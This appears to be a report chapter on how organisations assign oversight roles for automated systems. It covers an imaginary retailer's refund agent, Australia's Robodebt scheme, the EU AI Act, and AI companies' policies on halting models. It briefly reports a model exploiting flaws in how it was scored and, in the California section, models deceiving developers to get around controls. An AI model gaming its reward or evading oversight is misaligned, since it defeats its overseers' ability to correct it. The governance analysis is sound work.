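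Rotation gives a new person the chance to notice what the previous one missed or hid. US bank regulators have long recommended that staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks away each year, because many frauds need daily attention to stay hidden. The leave works only if someone else does the absent person's job. In a firm of three, rotation can mean that people check their own earlier work, so the outside accountant should check the work from the months before each change.

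When the shop can recover a payment, reviewing it afterwards takes the least work. Checking 30 random refunds a month, at five minutes each, takes two and a half hours. If a tenth of refunds are wrong, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 26%, so the shop might also check every refund above a certain amount. Even a very small organisation should get a second person's approval before taking an action that nobody can reverse.

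### The refund agent's role sheet

The retailer's original arrangement named five role holders but no deputies. If the finance controller had resigned during the pause, nobody could have approved a restart, and a manager in a hurry might have restarted the agent without approval.

Each deputy needs a working login, practice in using it and the same restrictions as the person they replace. A deputy controller who works in customer service would undo the separation whenever the controller took a holiday. Nobody should cover two posts at once if they must be kept apart under the table of ten pairs. Overdue concerns therefore go to the chair of the board's audit committee instead of the chief executive, who may be standing in as owner.

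A stand-in's appointment also needs an end date, or the firm may never fill the post. The UK's Senior Managers Regime has allowed someone without the regulator's approval to cover an unexpected absence for up to 12 weeks. The retailer sets a shorter limit. While a post is empty, the agent should do less, or people outside the department should take over the post's duties.

The completed sheet also shortens the chief risk officer's deadline from two working days to four hours and limits the agent to €100 per refund and €5,000 a day.

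| Role | Holder | Deputy | Restriction | If neither is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Head of customer service | Deputy head of customer service | Does not audit the agent or receive concerns about it | The chief executive becomes the owner that day; the agent stops after 30 days without a permanent owner |
| Decision authority | Finance controller | Treasurer | Does not approve a rule they drafted | Nobody changes a rule or restarts the agent; existing rules expire on their review dates |
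| Intervention authority | Duty officer on shift; the owner and controller may also stop the agent | On-call duty officer | Does not restart the agent | The agent pauses automatically if no duty officer logs in within 15 minutes of a shift's start |
| Escalation authority | Any employee, to the chief risk officer, who answers within four hours | General counsel receives concerns | The receiver took no part in the disputed decision | The concern goes to the chair of the audit committee, and the disputed refunds stop until someone answers |
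| Audit authority | Head of internal audit, who reports to the audit committee | Senior internal auditor | Has not run the agent or approved its rules in the past 12 months | The audit committee hires an outside firm, and nobody may delete the agent's records |

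## What happened to the five roles in Australia's Robodebt scheme?

A role sheet like the retailer's is of little use if the people on it withhold what they know or ignore what they learn. People did both in Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used software to claim back welfare payments. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an unlawful method to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme began and why it lasted so long. All sums in this section are in Australian dollars.

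### How averaging created debts

Australian law based the benefits involved on what a person earned each fortnight, so someone who earned nothing for a few weeks got help during those weeks. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had long compared the earnings people declared with the figures their employers gave the tax office. It treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and asked employers for details where necessary.

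Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, usually online. According to the commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), if they did not, or if they simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had named, often a whole year. It then worked out what benefit the person should have received on that income. DHS demanded the difference and could add a 10% penalty.

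Mia, an imaginary student, can claim a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight. She studies for 16 fortnights, earns nothing and correctly receives $8,000. She then works full time for ten fortnights, earns $2,600 in each and claims no benefit. She has earned $26,000 in the year and owes the government nothing.

The software divides $26,000 by 26 and assumes that Mia earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no job. Her benefit on that income would be

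500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50

so the software concludes that DHS overpaid her by $450 in each of 16 fortnights, or $7,200. With the penalty, DHS demands $7,920.

Someone who earned $1,000 in all 26 fortnights, and hid it while claiming benefits for 16 of them, would owe the $7,200. That person would have the same annual total as Mia, so nobody could tell them apart from the total alone. According to an Austaxpolicy article about research for the royal commission, averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

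Mia could clear herself with payslips, but DHS asked about income from up to five years earlier, and its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Many never saw the letters. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who went through the online system.

### Two departments and one approval

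Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. DHS designed and ran it, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy and law. DHS needed advice from DSS on whether averaging was lawful, and DSS had to be told what the software would do. Marise Payne was the minister for DHS, and Scott Morrison, later prime minister, was the minister for DSS. Both had been replaced by the time the online system opened in 2016.

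The information in the proposal changed on its way to Cabinet:

| Document | Did it describe averaging? | What did it say about the law? |
|---|---|---|
| DSS legal advice, late 2014 | Yes | Averaging might not be consistent with the legislation |
| Briefing to ministers, February 2015 | Yes | The proposal would need new legislation |
| Proposal to Cabinet, March 2015 | No | The proposal needed no new legislation |

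The last document also stated that the scheme would not change how DHS assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. The approval was nominal because the committee lacked the information it needed to refuse.

The commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the proposal had fundamentally changed. It still covered 866,857 possible overpayments, and the expected savings had fallen only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, officers would have needed 43 years to examine that many cases, so the savings depended on processing the cases without officers. An approver with no legal training could have done this calculation and asked what would replace the officers.

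The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which re-examined these events. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had deliberately told two DSS officials that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, and had also removed references to averaging from the text. Its account of the other officials is more complicated than the royal commission's. Some at DHS honestly believed that averaging was lawful as a last resort, because officers had sometimes used it after a thorough search for better evidence. The two DSS officials realised before the Cabinet decision that the scheme did use averaging, and they too came to believe it was lawful as a last resort.

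The two inquiries also disagree about Morrison. He had signed the February briefing, which said the law would have to change, and a month later he took a proposal to Cabinet that said it would not. The royal commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why. It also rejected his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. Morrison disputes these findings. The NACC accepted that he saw no inconsistency, since departments often changed their views while developing a proposal and ministers relied on the final version. This proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio, and the committee worked mainly from summaries. The NACC added that if he had asked, DSS would probably have replied that it now understood how the scheme complied with the law.

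That reply would have told Morrison little. Asking to see the legal advice itself could have produced the 2014 opinion, and would have required no knowledge of social security law. The royal commission recommended that departments attach such advice to every proposal.

The inquiries also had different purposes. The NACC was looking for dishonesty, and it accepted that ministers answer to Cabinet for their departments' failings even when they are not personally at fault. Morrison could therefore be accountable for the proposal without having acted corruptly.

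### Why tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

People who received a demand could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Several of its members set debts aside because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Each ruling settled only one person's debt. DHS corrected that debt by getting other evidence, as the tribunal directed, but kept averaging everyone else's income.

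DHS could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the dispute public. It did not, and the first tier did not publish its decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the royal commission found this had shielded DSS from bad publicity. Few people could appeal at all, because the debt notices did not explain how DHS had calculated the debt.

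The law required the head of DSS to take relevant tribunal decisions into account. Under an agreement between the departments, DHS was supposed to refer important rulings to DSS, so DHS chose which rulings against its own practice DSS would see. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran DHS's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the scheme (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). The tribunal was independent, but it lacked a working escalation right because it had no way to put questions about the scheme as a whole to someone who had to answer them.

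### What became of legal advice and staff warnings

DSS obtained legal advice three times, and the advice that supported the scheme was the weakest of the three. In early 2017, after newspapers had begun to report wrong debts, an in-house lawyer wrote that DHS could use averaging "as a last resort". The lawyer cited no legislation or case to support this, and the royal commission found that pressure on the lawyer had influenced the advice.

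In 2018 DHS referred a tribunal ruling to DSS, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm's draft advice, received in August, concluded that the law did not permit averaging. DSS did not have the draft finalised or act on it, and the scheme ran for another 15 months. The royal commission recommended that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had decided not to.

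Front-line staff also saw the errors. Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, told the royal commission that she had written to the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, in 2017 with detailed concerns, but the averaging continued. Nobody outside the department had a duty to reply to such concerns. The commission recommended that managers set up a process for reviewing and responding to feedback from front-line staff.

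DHS also hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to review the scheme, and paid for a final report that it never received. The royal commission found that Campbell told PwC not to deliver it, which she denied under oath. The NACC concluded that the instruction more likely came from her deputy, Malisa Golightly, without Campbell's involvement. Golightly had died before either inquiry. PwC had already given the minister the report's criticisms in a confidential presentation, so the NACC thought the instruction was meant to keep them from the public.

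### The Ombudsman's inquiry

DHS was able to stop the scheme. According to the NACC, DHS paused the online system in January 2017 to fix problems with how it ran, and resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported in April. An outside examination before a restart is a good precaution, but the Ombudsman did not have all the evidence.

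The Ombudsman had opened an inquiry on 10 January and used a statutory power to request documents, including legal advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) confirms that DHS withheld some of the documents. DSS first sent only the favourable 2017 advice. When the Ombudsman's staff asked for earlier advice, DSS sent the 2014 opinion and said that DHS had since changed the proposal to meet its concerns. The supposed change, allowing recipients to correct the income figures, had always been part of the plan.

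The Ombudsman's staff had some doubts about the departments' advice. Louise Macleod, who led the investigation, could not persuade the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, to include the team's concerns about averaging in the final report, according to The Canberra Times' *Department misled independent watchdog on robodebt*. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Glenn later said he had also doubted the advice and should have referred the matter to a tribunal.

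The Ombudsman wrote in his report that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. In that sense, even Mia's $7,200 debt is accurate, because the arithmetic is correct and only the assumption about when she worked is wrong. Ministers and officials cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2019 DHS persuaded the Ombudsman to leave legality out of a follow-up report.

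The Ombudsman was independent and had a legal right to evidence, two of the main parts of audit authority, but relied on the departments to search their own files honestly. The royal commission recommended legally requiring departments and their staff to help the Ombudsman, and giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information. Neither change would have required Glenn to publish his doubts.

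### How the scheme ended and what it cost

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, brought by Madeleine Masterton, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish her debt. DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. But it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, who concluded in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence.

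The government announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. On 27 November, in the case brought by Deanna Amato, the court declared, with the government's agreement, that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. In May 2020, facing a class action that the Solicitor-General said the government would lose, it promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts.

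| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Claimed from about 433,000 people | At least $1,763 million |
| Collected from about 381,000 of them | About $751 million |
| Class action settlement in 2020, including legal costs | $112 million |
| Further settlement in 2025 | $475 million |

The first two figures come from Justice Bernard Murphy's 2021 judgment approving the first settlement. The royal commission put the refunds slightly lower, at $746 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The refunds only returned people's own money, so any compensation came from the settlements. Claimants appealed after the royal commission uncovered new evidence about what officials knew, and the government agreed to the second settlement in September 2025.

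Money could not make good all the harm. Families told the royal commission about relatives who had killed themselves after receiving demands.

### Who has answered for it

No minister or official has faced criminal charges over the scheme. Murphy called it a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence in 2021 that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful.

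In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. The 12 included Campbell and Renée Leon, who succeeded her as head of DHS in September 2017. Leon's breaches included misrepresenting legal advice and delaying advice to the minister. Both women disputed the findings against them, and Leon said she had acted as quickly as she could to get definitive advice. Neither could lose pay or rank, because they had left the public service. The royal commission had recommended allowing formal disciplinary declarations against former employees.

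In April 2024 the NACC decided not to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it. Its inspector then found that the commissioner, Paul Brereton, had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of them. An independent former judge reconsidered the decision, and a deputy commissioner led a new investigation without Brereton.

The NACC's report, published in March 2026, found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and by Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary who had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared Morrison, Campbell and two others of corrupt conduct. The NACC's power to compel answers helped establish what happened, but the law bars prosecutors from using what Withnell and Wilson said in its hearings. The NACC did not refer either of them for prosecution because the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. ACOSS (2026), the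 main body representing Australia's community services, said the findings were devastating for the people harmed.

In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026), the former minister welcomed the report as a rejection of the case against him and blamed officials for giving ministers wrong advice. He also said implementation began after he had left the portfolio. That is true of the online system, but in July 2015, two months before he left, DHS had started a manual version that also relied on averaging.

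### What clearer roles might have changed

The NACC thought it very likely that competent independent legal advice would have stopped Cabinet from approving the scheme without a change in the law. It made no recommendations, because the government reported that it had already adopted the royal commission's proposals on legal advice and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

Independent advice would still have depended on an honest description of the scheme. A lawyer who received Withnell's description, which didn't mention averaging, might well have approved the scheme. Somebody also needed to compare the running system with the version Cabinet had approved. An auditor who checked 50 debts against the fortnightly payslips would probably have found the fault during the first pilots, whatever the proposal said.

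Clearer roles could also have helped with the tribunal rulings. If one named person had been accountable for the scheme's legality, and every ruling against averaging had gone to that person and to a lawyer outside DHS, it would have been harder to treat each ruling as an isolated mistake. A rule that kept disputed debts on hold until someone determined whether averaging was lawful would have given both departments a reason to do so quickly.

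New roles would have helped less where people already had the information and the authority to act. Wilson knew about the 2014 advice and was senior enough to give it to the Ombudsman. Glenn had doubts and could have published them. DSS had the Clayton Utz draft and could have asked the Solicitor-General for a ruling in 2018, a year before DHS did. Stopping the scheme would have meant giving up savings the government had already announced and admitting that it had taken money unlawfully. Anyone in these posts would have faced the same pressure, but officials who expected to answer personally for staying silent would at least have had a reason to resist it.

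## How do laws and AI companies assign these roles now?

Robodebt's officials worked under general rules for ministers and public servants. Some newer laws and company policies set out who must oversee an AI system, who may refuse to release it and who must stop using it when something goes wrong. Most deal with approval before release. Few give anyone the power to stop a system already in use, and almost none cover who may restart it.

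### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score loan applicants or screen job candidates. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The imaginary retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Under the amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

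Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This list covers most of what an approver needs to make a real decision, but it leaves out time. A bank could train an overseer well, let them reject any loan score and then give them 2,000 scores a day to review. The overseer would have to argue that "support" includes enough hours to do the job.

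The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law may exempt police and border authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set them to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments as the reasons. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

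Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A government that already uses a high-risk AI system to reclaim welfare payments could therefore have more than three years before it must give the system's overseers a stop button.

### What the Act leaves open

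Suppose a bank's loan-scoring system starts refusing three times as many applicants as usual one Saturday after these rules apply. The overseer on duty can interrupt it. If the bank has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator.

That duty falls on the bank as a whole, and the Act lets the bank organise its own staff. It doesn't require the bank to appoint a deputy for an overseer who is ill or afraid to act. Regulators can have a system withdrawn or recalled, but Perez points out that no public authority may order anyone to use the stop button.

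It is also unclear what evidence should lead the bank to stop the system. The bank must monitor the system using the provider's instructions, so the provider influences what the bank looks for. Perez notes that the deployer has no independent way to find risks that the instructions miss. The bank could partly make up for this by setting its own trigger for a stop, such as a refusal rate twice the usual level.

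Once someone switches the system off, nobody has to confirm that it has stopped. The Act does not define a safe state or name anyone who may approve a restart, so the bank could restart the system on Monday just because applications were piling up. The law could require the bank to record who approved the restart and on what evidence. Involving a regulator every time a bank paused its software for an hour would be excessive.

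The EU AI Act's rules on accountability apply mainly to providers. Article 17 requires them to write down the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Unlike the UK's Senior Managers Regime, the Act does not make a named manager personally answerable to a regulator.

Audit powers are stronger. Providers must give regulators documents and logs on request, and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The July 2026 amendments let the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, inspect the companies it supervises, demand explanations of their systems and appoint independent auditors. If a company doesn't cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover until it does. By contrast, the Ombudsman in the Robodebt case relied on the departments' own searches, and METR relied on Anthropic's consent.

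### Four functions in the EU's Code of Practice

Another part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced ones. These developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code, along with a statement from the experts who led the drafting, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these extra duties.

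Measure 8.1 of the Code splits responsibility for a model's large-scale ("systemic") risks into four functions:

| Function | Holder in a large company | Allowance for smaller firms | Closest of the five roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body | One board member may do most of it | Accountability: the body that receives the account |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | None | Accountability: the owner |
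| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | The executive may also run research or products | None, though this person could receive escalated concerns |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the arrangements itself | Audit authority |

The functions resemble the three lines model with a board on top. Making the head of research an owner is sensible, because that person can change how the company builds its models. The separate risk executive matters because the head of research also benefits when a model is released. These protections are weaker in a small firm, where the board may end up judging its own oversight and the executive who monitors the risks may be the one who creates them. A start-up of 20 people might have no better option, but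 an outside reviewer would help if its model is as dangerous as a large company's.

The four functions do not include the authority to decide. Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed with a model only if the company has determined that the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't specify who determines this. The company must afterwards explain to the regulator, the AI Office, how it decided.

The Code also gives no particular person the authority to intervene without the owner's consent. If the risks are unacceptable, the company must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. But a company could follow the Code and still need its head of products to agree before withdrawing one of that department's products.

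Measure 8.3 asks companies to promote "a healthy risk culture" and gives examples of its signs. In a company with such a culture, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and they say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. They use the internal reporting channels, and managers act appropriately on the reports. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who tells the authorities about a model's risks and reasonably believes what they say.

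These signs are worth checking, but they don't amount to escalation authority because they don't give an employee a named recipient outside the chain of command, a deadline or a right to an answer. The lead drafters recognised a related gap in the law and recommended that the AI Office set up its own whistleblower channel with fixed response times.

The Code's rules on evidence are stronger. Companies must give the AI Office their reports on each model without redactions, except where national security law requires them, so the office can read material that a company leaves out of the public version.

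### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez compared forty laws, standards and company frameworks for AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system. Such a requirement may let a public authority order a company to stop a system, oblige the company to comply, or make developers build in the ability to stop it.

| Instrument | Who may order a stop, or must carry one out | What triggers it |
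|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseers may interrupt a system, deployers must suspend its use, and regulators may have it withdrawn | Mainly a suspected risk or breach |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and providers must rectify, suspend or recall a system, and state agencies may order suspension or recall | A serious incident |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
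| South Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister may order a company to end a violation | A breach of safety duties |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers must stop generating illegal content, and regulators may suspend the service | Illegal content, then a serious case or a refusal to correct it |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | Providers must limit or stop the service, and regulators may order this | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct faults |
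| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer removes the system's ability to label its output |

Only the EU and Vietnamese laws and the older South Korean one apply to a running system. The others provide for suspending a service or somebody's right to use it. Vietnam's law comes closest to a complete arrangement, because the company must act and a state agency can step in. In South Korea, whoever receives a shutdown request must comply unless there is good cause to refuse. But Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, since any agency may make the request and none is responsible for preparing for it.

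According to Perez, no instrument settles who may authorise a return to service or what evidence that person needs.

The low proportion, seven out of forty, depends on what Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws about companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or company commitments, which are not binding law. The survey also leaves out laws about particular industries, such as the Texas law that lets the state suspend permission for an unsafe automated vehicle. The contents of the seven are better evidence than the proportion, and they show that even the binding rules do not cover restarting a system.

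### California, Singapore and the White House accord

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. Perez explains that these developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

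The law does not give the office or any other authority the power to stop the model, and it does not require the office to do anything with the report. A developer can therefore meet its reporting duty while the model keeps running, without anyone outside the company having decided whether it should.

SB 53 does more for employees. A developer may not retaliate against safety staff who tell a superior, the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and inform their officers and directors of reports every quarter. This is closer to escalation authority than anything in the EU's Code because somebody has to respond. However, the response can be an update on an investigation rather than a decision,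 and a month is a long time to wait for it if the model is causing harm.

Singapore had no binding AI statute in July 2026, but its Infocomm Media Development Authority had published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January. The framework advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do and to require a person's approval at chosen checkpoints, particularly for actions that are hard to reverse. It also recommends checking over time whether this oversight still works. That advice addresses approval in name only more directly than the EU Act does.

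In September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Perez notes that the accord contains nothing about halting a system. A company could set up all four and still have nobody on duty with the authority to switch off a model when the auditor finds a dangerous fault.

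### Who can hold back a model at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that develops OpenAI's models. The Foundation confirms that its board has a Safety and Security Committee. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object to OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring in return for several commitments.

OpenAI has committed to letting the committee require safety measures and halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The company's directors must also consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

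The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, whose decisions he may have to block. He may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get, which gives him better access to information than many approvers have. Fortune (2025) reports that California's attorney general secured similar observation rights. But the commitments require only one other nonprofit director to stay off the company's board. The rest may sit on both boards, and would then be overseeing themselves.

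There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, reports that in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, Kolter testified that the committee had delayed releases. This shows that its approval is more than a formality in at least some cases, but it doesn't show how closely the committee examines the releases it approves.

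Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which covers the earlier stages, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. As Perez recounts, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments. Development continued, which may have been reasonable if the new controls were good, since the tests were preliminary. But OpenAI set the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it and chose the response, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether it should have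 stopped development entirely.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company manages catastrophic risks. Under the policy, the company publishes Risk Reports in which it explains why it is going ahead with its models. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, has a role in some of these decisions.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that both Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve any decision to proceed that is based partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic's model adds to a world in which other companies' models already exist. This extra check is well placed, because any company could argue that a dangerous model adds little when competitors have similar ones, and if all of them did so, none would stop.

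Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust some audit authority. The Trust may request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The power to approve reviewers may matter more than the briefings, given what happened when factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors. Anthropic also has a policy for staff who want to report breaches of its safety rules. In early 2026 it added more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

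The policy lets Anthropic pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, and the company has done so at least twice. Perez reports that in August 2026 it disclosed two pauses it had not announced at the time: in February it rolled back part of a model's training after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and in April it froze some training environments. These pauses show that people inside Anthropic can stop work on a model, but a freedom to pause is weaker than a duty to do so, and outsiders could not check the decisions when they were made.

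Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has sections on outside review and governance. Perez finds that the policy commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios about its competitors, but that it does not cover models already running.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, last updated in April 2026, has the same gap. Under it, the company withholds a model if the risk left after all safeguards is unacceptable. Perez points out that the company makes this judgement before deployment, and that the framework offers no response for a model already in use.

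Concentrating on release is practical because a company has the most control over a model before customers depend on it, and holding it back harms fewer people than withdrawing it later. But testing can miss a dangerous ability or a way around the safeguards, and developers may learn of it only after millions of people have started using the model. They would then have to work out who has the authority to withdraw the model while the harm continued.

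In its 2022 Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft asks developers to make sure overseers understand when and how to interrupt a system. It also asks for a plan to roll the system back, including how long this would take. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Stopping a model is more likely to work if the model accepts shutdown, but Microsoft still has to decide which employees may order a stop.

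### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over who could stop two of the company's models and on what grounds. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with screening programs that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted. Only a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations could use it, under a programme run with the government.

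Three days later the Commerce Department issued the order against foreign access that led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

The government relied on national security powers over exports. The only specific security finding it gave was the demonstrated way around the safeguards, and it did not publish the order or its exact legal basis. Anthropic replied that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

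Both sides had a point. Anthropic lost business with every day of the suspension, so it was a poor judge of whether its own model was safe enough. The government may also have had intelligence it could not reveal. But nobody outside the government could test a reason it kept secret.

US law provided no better way to halt a model. An executive order on advanced AI, signed a week earlier, did not name anyone who could do so and stated explicitly that it did not authorise compulsory approval before release. In the same period, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, which rested only on voluntary agreements.

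The restart was more orderly than the stop. The government checked Anthropic's fix before full access returned, so someone other than the developer looked at evidence about the fault. But no rule required this check, and the next company in the same position may get a different procedure or none.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would give the government a clearer legal basis for stopping AI systems. After a defined kind of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down its technology. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary would have to answer within five days. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and a court could review the result. These provisions would meet some of Anthropic's objections. But the bill might not have covered the June case, because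 it applies only after an incident has happened. It also sets no conditions for letting the technology run again.

### The five roles compared

The table shows who holds each role under the main provisions described above. A dash means those provisions don't assign the role to any identifiable person or body, although someone at a company may still do the work. The decision authority column covers only approval before release or use, because none of the entries names anyone who may approve a restart.

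| Instrument or company | Accountability | Decision authority | Intervention authority | Escalation authority | Audit authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Managers and staff named in the provider's own framework | — | Overseers | — | Regulators |
| EU Code of Practice | Research or product executives, who answer to a board committee | — | — | — | Internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |
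| California's SB 53 | — | — | — | Staff, through an anonymous channel with monthly updates | — |
| White House accord | A board committee | — | — | — | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| OpenAI | Company directors, whom the nonprofit can remove | Company leadership; the safety committee may refuse | — | — | The safety committee |
| Anthropic | — | The board and the Trust, if the case rests partly on marginal risk | — | — | Outside reviewers approved by the Trust |
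| Google DeepMind | — | — | — | — | — |

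## What changes when an AI agent acts, approves or monitors?

The laws and company policies described so far mostly give the five roles to people and institutions, but companies now hand parts of that work to AI agents. At the imaginary retailer, one agent could pay refunds while a second approved unusual ones, a third watched the totals and a fourth sorted records for internal audit. Each agent would be using a person's authority, and the retailer would need to know who that person was.

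### What an agent can do in each role

| Role | What an agent can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision authority | Approve or refuse single cases within limits | Set the limits and approve any restart |
| Intervention authority | Pause a system when a measurement crosses a threshold | Choose the threshold, and be able to stop the system too |
| Escalation authority | Raise an alarm and attach the evidence | Receive the question and answer it |
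| Audit authority | Sort records and pick out cases to examine | Choose the questions, check a sample and report the finding |
| Accountability | Supply information about what it did | Answer for the outcome |

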